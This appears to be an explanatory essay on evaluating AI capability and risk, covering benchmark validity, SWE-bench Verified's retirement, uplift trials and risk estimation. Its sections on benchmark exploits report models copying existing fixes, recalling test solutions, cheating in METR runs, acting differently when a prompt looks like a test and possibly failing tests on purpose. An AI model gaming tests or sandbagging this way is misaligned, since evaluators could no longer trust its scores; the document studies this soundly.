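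The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Three other findings suggested that the length of the answers was not the only cause. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. They did no better when the prompt contained the solution method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11, which suggests that familiarity with the puzzle mattered more than the number of moves.

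Lawsen (2025), who wrote *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* with the help of Claude Opus, raised two objections. First, six or more pairs cannot cross the river under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, yet the marking program counted every such attempt as a failure. Second, he argued that the larger towers needed more text than the models could produce, and that models could write a program that prints the moves when asked, even for 15 disks.

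The objection to the river-crossing puzzles is decisive for the larger crossings, because failing an impossible puzzle is not evidence that a model lacks ability. The objection does not apply to the smaller crossing, which takes 11 moves.

Output limits explain less than Lawsen suggested. If a move takes about 10 tokens, a limit of 64,000 leaves room for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not 13 (8,191), and the models were already failing at around 8 to 10. Small slips may explain more of the collapse, because accuracy on the whole puzzle can fall sharply even when skill at each step stays the same. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 8 disks in 77% of attempts, 10 disks in 36% and 12 disks in 2%. The results of asking for a program prove little either way, because the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model could recall it.

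Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran Apple's tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only river crossings that have a solution, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when they could work in stages, so the length of the answer was not the only obstacle. The Apple result still shows that those 2025 models were weak at carrying out long procedures without tools, but it does not show that their reasoning was an illusion.

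### The harm in claiming too little

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) argues that understating AI's abilities is risky, even though it can seem safe to researchers because overly modest claims embarrass nobody. He argues that language researchers, reacting against hype, had fallen into the habit of overstating models' failures, for instance by citing results on outdated models or on questions chosen because models got them wrong.

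He describes two harms. Researchers who say that systems cannot do what users see them doing every day lose credibility, and people are then less likely to heed their warnings about biased software for screening job applicants. Understating progress also leaves society less time to prepare for more capable systems. A government that had taken the March 2026 scores as proof that AI could not learn unfamiliar games would have had to revise its view within months.

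Bowman objects to conclusions that go beyond the conditions under which a model failed, and his objection applies equally to exaggerated claims of success. He does not ask researchers to stop publishing failures. A failure reported with its exact conditions helps users avoid mistakes and gives developers something to fix.

### When does failure justify "cannot"?

There may always be an untried prompt that would work, but people still routinely accept claims of inability. For example, they accept that a pocket calculator cannot translate Greek, whatever keys someone presses.

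For language models, the best evidence that a model cannot do a task comes from the failures of independent teams that want to succeed. Suppose that a workable method exists and that any serious team would have a 30% chance of finding it. Ten independent teams would then all miss it less than 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But if all ten use the same scaffold, their failures are little more evidence than a single failure. The 30% is also a guess, and it would be much too high for teams that each spent an afternoon on the problem.

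Prize competitions come close to these conditions. ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series, requires solvers to work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. In 2025, 1,455 teams competed on it, with a grand prize for reaching 85%. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the winners reached 24%. People had solved all of the puzzles, and the teams had money and reputation to gain, so it was reasonable to conclude that nobody could reach 85% with the methods of that year under the competition's rules.

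Four teams passed 85% in December 2026, and the best score was 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It is still true that no entry in 2025 came near 85%, but a general claim that AI cannot solve these puzzles would have been out of date about a year later. Such conclusions should therefore include a date and describe the systems they cover.

A claim of inability is also more convincing when the failures follow a pattern. If M finds every planted error in workbooks with up to five linked sheets, half of the errors in workbooks with ten, and none in workbooks with twenty, then its tools and instructions evidently work, and the number of linked sheets is a plausible limit. If it also fails on one-sheet workbooks, the evaluator should suspect her setup first. Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, in which case even repeated failures in careful tests can understate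 what they can do.

With this kind of evidence, an evaluator can defend a claim such as "The 2 November 2026 version of M does not find errors that span twenty linked sheets, and three independent teams with a month each could not get it to do so." She should also state what would change her mind, such as a single success that another team can repeat.

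## Does passing a test show that a model can do the work outside it?

Suppose M, the invented spreadsheet checker, passes its preregistered test. It finds 180 of the 200 planted errors and returns "no error" for 92 of the 100 correct workbooks. The evaluator may then make the strongest claim in her plan, which covers only workbooks with at most one planted error. But the accounting firm wants to know whether M can do the first check of its clients' books.

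The answer depends on the test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability the firm cares about. Even with a preregistered plan, M could score high for reasons that don't help the firm. The test may cover too little of the work, since finding planted formula errors doesn't show that M can detect an invoice the client forgot to enter. Some of the workbooks and their corrected versions may have been online and ended up in M's training data. Or the program that planted the errors may have given those cells a slightly different number format, and M may be reporting cells because of their format.

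Psychologists check construct validity in several ways. They check whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the ability (content validity) and whether the score predicts later performance (predictive validity). They also check whether scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and not with those on tests of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). If the models that did well on the workbooks were mainly those that did well on spelling tests, the evaluator would have reason to doubt that the workbooks measured bookkeeping.

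### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often the people who make benchmarks address such questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, narrowed them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

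| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2% |
| Give evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compare the results with human performance | 32.4% |
| Compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. About 12% of the papers relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning questions chosen because they were easy to get, and another 27% did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore does not predict how it would do with larger numbers.

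The review recommends that designers:

1. define the ability precisely;
2. keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score;
3. choose items that represent the whole range of tasks;
4. explain the limits of any reused data;
5. check for contamination and keep some items secret;
6. compare models with statistical methods;
7. study the errors that models make;
8. justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

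They apply this list to GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and judge it generally valid for school mathematics. But they want more clarity when people extend the results to "logical reasoning".

The percentages describe what researchers wrote in their papers, and whether they defended a benchmark there doesn't determine how well it measures an ability. Classifying the papers also involved judgement. When second reviewers assessed 46 of them, their agreement with the first reviewers was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including one of the most widely used.

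### SWE-bench Verified, from launch to retirement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to write a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. These tests come from the fix that the project's own programmers wrote.

By August 2024, OpenAI had concluded that the benchmark underestimated what models could do. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some tests required details that the report never mentioned. One required a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 problems, with three people checking each. It discarded a problem if any of the three found a serious fault, which eliminated 68.3%, and published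 500 of the remainder as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the old benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new problems were easier on average, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible ones. The new benchmark still covered a narrow range of work. Developers estimated that 196 of the 500 fixes would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and only 45 would take more than an hour. OpenAI also warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the solutions in training, because the projects were public.

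By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only 6 percentage points in six months. To find out why progress had slowed, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5% the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way, in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the other 5.1% had various defects.

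The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. That percentage corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model working only from the description would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, which left little room to tell the best models apart.

Some models had evidently memorized more than that. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not specify. The setting appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If recall explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 points to GPT-5.2's score, as much as the best score had gained in six months.

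OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the benchmark, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced an original fix or the exact text of a description for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This proves the models had seen some of the material, though OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how much.

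Faulty tests lower the score by rejecting good fixes, while recall raises it by helping a model pass those tests. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The climb from 33% to about 80% probably reflects a good deal of real improvement, and OpenAI says the benchmark was a strong signal of progress at first. But the last few points of that climb were weak evidence of which models could program better.

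OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. One task description called for a single space, but the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, no model could have scored above about 70% using the descriptions alone. Either some broken tasks can be passed that way, or the models had information from elsewhere.

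### Full marks for no work

A benchmark with sound tasks can still give points to a model that hasn't done them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The tasks included programming, browsing the web and operating a desktop computer. The team at the University of California, Berkeley, built a system that looks for weaknesses in how benchmarks award points. It found 219 separate flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, describes an earlier Berkeley demonstration that scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on another and 73% on the last.

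These experiments show that a model can get such scores without the ability, but they don't show that any published score was obtained this way. Models do sometimes take such shortcuts unprompted, however. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers reported 81.4% on SWE-bench although the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from existing fixes. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved a few of those problems without copying.

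Designers can repair many of the flaws. Wang and colleagues used the same system to alternate between finding and patching weaknesses in four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. The share of tasks on which the system could score without doing the work fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of the four benchmarks it fell to zero within three rounds.

When a model cheats on some test runs, the way evaluators count those runs can greatly change the result. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* quotes METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the cheating runs as failures gave a horizon of about 11 hours, leaving them out gave about 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.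 The 11-hour figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. The 71-hour figure may be too high if the model cheated mostly on tasks it found hard. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

### When people use the model

Even a score that reflects a real ability may not predict what happens when people rely on the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each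 scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned the participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
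| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The participants with a model chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Part of the loss occurred in the conversations. When participants described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate.

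Medical exam questions would not have predicted how poorly people did when using the models. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Replacing the participants with language models that played patients did not improve the prediction much. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of the people.

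The researchers preregistered the comparison with the control group, but added the tests of models alone afterwards to help explain the results. The comparison in the table is therefore exploratory, although a gap of 60 points is far too large to be chance. The participants were also not ill, and the models date from 2024, so a newer model may be better at asking about missing symptoms. The researchers are unsure whether better exam scores will help real users, and only another trial with people could settle that.

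The exam scores accurately measured whether a model could identify a condition from a complete description, the kind a doctor writes after asking the right questions. Advising the public also includes asking those questions and making sure the person understands the answer.

### A test made of paid projects

Another way to narrow the gap is to test models on real jobs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. In October 2025, the best agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects, while leading models were solving about three quarters of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. The two tests cover different kinds of work, but the programming score would have been a badly misleading guide to whether AI could replace most freelancers.

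Anyone who took the 2.5% as a lasting limit would have been wrong within about a year. Less than eight months after the launch, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at its high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and three other models in the same table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. The published percentages are all consistent with a set of 240 projects. If there were 240, Fable 5.2 completed 99 of them, and the 95% Wilson interval is about 35% to 48%, well above the 1% to 5% for the best agent of 2025.

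The Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with stronger scaffolds, which account for some of the rise. This matters to someone comparing the models, but not to a client, who can use the stronger scaffolds too.

Completing 41.3% of projects is still different from doing 41.3% of a freelancer's job, because the client has to check every project unless the agent reliably warns which ones it got wrong. A freelance project also has a brief and a final delivery, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in many workplaces tasks depend on one another and on other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Benchmarks mostly avoid such tasks because they are hard to mark.

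### What benchmarks can still establish

Researchers have relied on benchmarks throughout the rise of modern AI, despite their many flaws. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts how machine-learning researchers put theirs on the internet and competed on the same questions for years. In theory, their methods should have become fitted to those questions and failed elsewhere, but progress continued.

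One explanation is that a test can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. Hardt's preface treats these rankings, more than the absolute scores, as the scientific product of benchmarking, according to a summary on daily.dev. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes a 2019 study in which researchers collected new photographs in the same way as the originals. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

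Rankings can stay the same when a test changes if the change affects all models similarly. The invented model that solves 100% of short problems, 85% of medium ones and 40% of long ones had an expected score of 82 on one test and 70 on another, where 20 long problems replaced short ones. A second model that does worse on all three kinds would be expected to rank below it on both tests. But a model with success rates of 90%, 80% and 60% would have expected scores of 80 and 74, putting it behind on the first test and ahead on the second. The ranking is certain to hold for any mixture of problems only if one model does at least as well as the other on every kind.

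This defence is weaker for language models, because developers train them on different data and some developers do more than others to prepare their models for the kinds of question that appear in benchmarks. Koyejo cites work by Hardt and two colleagues showing that these differences distort comparisons between model families, even when no questions have leaked. There is also no single ranking to preserve, because even similar tasks often rank models differently. Zhang (2025) makes this point in *Why LLM Benchmarking is Broken and How to Fix It*, though he agrees with Hardt, his co-author, that good rankings are the goal. He compares the tasks to voters who disagree about the candidates. Adding more varied tasks makes the combined ranking less stable.

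Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. A developer checking whether a change helped can work with a rough measure, because a mistake only wastes a training run. A hospital deciding whether to let a model advise patients needs assurance that the model is fit for that work, since a misleading score can harm them. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) also accept that benchmarks are useful, but object to presenting a finite set of tasks as a measure of general ability.

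### From a score to a claim about work

If M scores higher than another model, the accounting firm has a good reason to try M first. But the firm needs evidence of how M performs on its own books before claiming that M can do the first check.

The test can differ from the work in how common errors are. Two thirds of the workbooks in the test were faulty, but suppose only 5% of clients' workbooks are. Among 1,000 of them, M would find 45 of the 50 errors if it did as well as on the test. It would also report errors in 8% of the 950 correct workbooks, or 76. Only 37% of its warnings would be right, compared with about 96% on the test (assuming it answered "no error" whenever it missed one). Although M's abilities are the same, an accountant who finds that most of its warnings are false may start to ignore them.

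Next, the firm can run M on last year's workbooks, where it knows which errors its accountants eventually corrected. These contain real client errors, including missing invoices and mistakes that span several sheets. Someone should read a sample of M's successes as well as its failures, to see whether it found each error by following the figures or by spotting odd formatting. The old records are incomplete, though, because they list only the errors that somebody noticed.

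The last step is a trial like the medical one. The firm would randomly assign new workbooks to accountants working with or without M, have a senior colleague check each one thoroughly, and count the remaining errors and the hours spent. If the accountants with M missed fewer errors in the same time, the firm could report that result, stating the version of M, the kinds of client and the period of the trial. It could not yet say that M can work alone, because an accountant read every warning in the trial.

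Some decisions need less evidence than this. An accountant who uses M to check her own household budget loses little if it misses something, so the test score is reason enough to try it. If a firm wants to stop checking some of its clients' books by hand, it should test that arrangement first and keep a second check in place until it has the results.

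## Why is a capability score not a measure of risk?

The accounting firm could learn how much M helps its accountants by running a trial with randomly assigned workbooks. Its insurer might want to know how much M could help a thief who targets the firm's clients. M's test scores are relevant to both, but they measure only what the model can do. The amount of harm also depends on who uses it, how often they try and what obstacles they face.

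### The parts of a risk estimate

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international guide for safety standards. Under this definition, a model's capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves" (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). The table explains the other terms using an invented case of invoice fraud.

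| Term | Meaning | In the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | something that could cause harm | a model that writes convincing business emails |
| Threat model | an account of who could cause which harm, by what steps, and what stands in the way | a thief poses as a supplier and asks a company to pay a real bill into a new account |
| Uplift | how much better people do with a model than with the means they already had | the thief's success rate with the model, compared with the rate without it |
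| Exposure | how many people or organisations the hazard can reach, and how often | the companies that accept payment details by email, and the number of attempts a year |
| Safeguards | whatever prevents the harm or limits it | the model's refusals, spam filters, a phone call to the supplier |
| Severity | how bad the harm is when it happens | the money lost in each successful fraud |

### A fraud in five steps

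Suppose the thief has to get through five steps. Each probability below assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The last column shows how much the overall chance of success would grow if a model made that step certain to succeed.

| Step | Chance of success | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Write an email that looks like the supplier's | 0.9 | 1.1 times |
| Get it past the spam filter | 0.8 | 1.25 times |
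| Persuade a clerk to change the account number | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Pass the company's phone check | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Move the money before the bank freezes it | 0.3 | 3.3 times |

The fraud succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0108, or about 1.1%. A model that writes flawless emails raises the first step's chance from 0.9 to 1.0 and the overall chance to only 1.2%, whereas raising the chance of passing the phone check from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the overall chance to about 2.2%. An evaluator who tests only email writing therefore measures the step where thieves need the least help.

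To turn this chance into a yearly loss, the insurer also needs the number of attempts and the harm per success:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose thieves make 2,000 attempts a year and each success costs a company $40,000.

| Situation | Chance of success | Attempts | Successes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.08% | 2,000 | 21.6 | $864,000 |
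| Phone check passed twice as often | 2.16% | 2,000 | 43.2 | $1,728,000 |
| Perfect emails | 1.2% | 2,000 | 24 | $960,000 |
| Perfect emails, ten times as many attempts | 1.2% | 20,000 | 240 | $9,600,000 |
| The same, with a phone check that stops 99% of frauds | 0.12% | 20,000 | 24 | $960,000 |

The model would get the same perfect score for writing emails in each of the last three rows, but the expected loss varies tenfold. Most of the harm comes from the low cost of the emails, which lets thieves try more often, and a test of email quality does not measure that effect. A better phone check then undoes the increase in expected loss without changing the model.

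The expected loss can also hide how bad the worst case is. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $864 million has an expected loss of $864,000, the same as 21.6 small frauds. An insurer can cover the small frauds from its premiums, but the large loss might bankrupt it. People who study catastrophic risks therefore pay attention to severity even when the probability is very low.

### From "it failed our tests" to "it is safe"

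Evaluators cannot let a model commit a real crime to see whether it succeeds, so they use proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler stand-ins for the harmful tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers use them. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or deals with the danger first. If the model fails, the developer assumes it is unlikely to be dangerous and the developer can release it.

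Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argue that this last step depends on assumptions that developers should have to state and defend. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. The evaluators could not get the model to do the proxy tasks.
2. Nobody who might misuse the model could get more out of it than they did.
3. A model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot do the harmful ones either.
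4. The proxy tasks cover every important way in which the model could cause harm.
5. Therefore the model is safe to release.

Only the first statement reports what happened in the test. The second concerns elicitation, or how well evaluators draw out the model's abilities. To assess misuse, evaluators have to do this better than the likely attackers, but they don't have to find the model's true limit. They may have an advantage, such as a version of the model that does not refuse, or permission to train it further. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run it.

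The third statement can be false if there is another way to cause the harm. Suppose the evaluators test whether M can talk its way through a mock phone check, and it can't. M might still help a thief pick out companies that make no phone check. The test result would be reassuring only if every successful fraud required the skill they tested. A model that can't do a task alone may also help a person who is stuck on one part of it, so some evaluators study people working with the model.

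The list of threats can be incomplete too. Evaluators who think only about invoices may overlook payroll fraud. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle cover the threats that human criminals would find, especially with help from experts in each field. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own against people's wishes. Such a system might find a way to cause harm that no human had considered, or fail the test on purpose.

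Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions, except where doing so would help attackers, and justify them to independent experts. If the justification is inadequate, they want development to stop. Requiring developers to list their assumptions seems easy to defend, since a developer that relies on an assumption ought to be able to name it. Requiring them to stop is far more disruptive because, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions well. Applied strictly, their rule would halt work on many advanced models whether or not those models were dangerous.

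### A minimum, but no maximum

In a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with more training or a better setup.

On one computer security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Other researchers then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated the threat.

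Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testing, however thorough, cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. That is right if an upper bound means a guarantee, but evaluators can still have good evidence that a model can't do a task, for example when several well-equipped teams all fail to get it to. Whether that evidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The accounting firm can accept some doubt about whether M could find errors across twenty linked sheets, but a government would want much less doubt about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

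Even the lower bound applies directly only to the test, not to harm, because a model may do better or worse on the problems real attackers face.

### Which mistake costs more?

Scientists usually guard more strictly against false positives than against missing a real effect, but in a safety test, a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

Suppose an unnecessary delay costs a developer $1 million, while releasing a dangerous model causes $99 million of harm. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected cost is 99p million dollars for releasing it and (1 − p) million dollars for delaying it. Delaying therefore has the lower expected cost whenever p is above 1%, so the developer should delay the release even if the model is 95% likely to be harmless.

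False alarms can keep a useful model from medical researchers, and people start to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on how much harm each does, which is often as uncertain as the danger.

A statistically insignificant result is not evidence of safety. A study with few participants will rarely produce a significant result, so a developer could "pass" by running a small study. It is better to decide beforehand how much uplift would be tolerable, and to call the result reassuring only if the whole confidence interval for the uplift lies below that level.

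### One hundred people and GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an experiment on 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with a student's knowledge of biology. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone answered five written tasks about information that could be misused. Experts graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

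| Average gain with GPT-4 | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 combinations, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

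The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the correction was wrong for this study. Researchers use it when they search through many possible effects without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI was clearly asking whether the model made people more accurate. He added that with only 25 people in each of the four conditions, failing to find a significant effect proved very little.

Marcus is right about the main question, because a single test of accuracy needs no correction for multiple comparisons. That correction is appropriate for asking whether the model helped on any of 50 combinations. A registered plan that named total accuracy as the main outcome would have prevented the argument. Marcus called for a larger study of experts with one preregistered test.

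Some of his other evidence is weaker. He notes that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if each task were a separate coin toss. But the same 50 biologists did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to include better biologists, it would tend to lead on all of them. He also points out that four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, against one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 17% of the time.

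We couldn't determine the size of the risk from either side's statistics. Participants only had to find and write down information. OpenAI notes that much of it was already easy to find online, yet biological attacks have been rare, so the harder steps are probably elsewhere. If so, GPT-4 may have helped with a step like the first one in the fraud. But the study could also understate the risk, because OpenAI's participants worked alone for up to five hours, and a determined group would have more time.

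Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, makes a similar criticism of a RAND Corporation study. RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan an attack, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no significant difference between their plans. It concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh objects that RAND tested only planning. RAND later added a team with a lot of experience of language models, which scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams, so a result from inexperienced users may not apply to experienced ones.

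### Novices in a laboratory

Hands-on work needs skills that written questions do not test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions during the summer of 2025. Together, the tasks modelled a process with beneficial and harmful uses.

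The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
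|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed one of them, the task with the clearest difference | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) |

On the main outcome, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, or about 14 and 31 people. Fewer people succeeded than planned, which left the study with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

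After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that a person with access to language models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, but this is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because someone who never starts a task also fails every later step. Still, the combined analysis favours a modest benefit over none, with about an 86% probability of some benefit.

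A modest benefit at each step can compound. If a model multiplied the chance of success at each of the fraud's five steps by 1.4, capped at 100%, the chance of the whole fraud succeeding would rise from 1.1% to 4.1%. The laboratory trial shows no sign of this, since the same analysis estimates a 1.32-fold gain for completing all three core tasks. But that estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

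The models in the trial had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so people might have expected a much larger effect. Novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, much like the members of the public who described their symptoms to a chatbot. Forty percent of the trial participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

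The trial measured how much the models helped inexperienced people with certain steps. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it could not measure how many people would want to cause harm. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. It is evidence against a very large benefit for novices from the models of mid-2025, but a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

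Neither study defined how much uplift would be too much. The July 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, written by an international group (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), makes setting such a limit a research priority and calls for uplift studies together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

### Scores as one part of an estimate

European guidance already separates capability from risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers who sign the code commit to estimating the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. A table of benchmark scores would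 not fulfil that commitment because it provides neither estimate.

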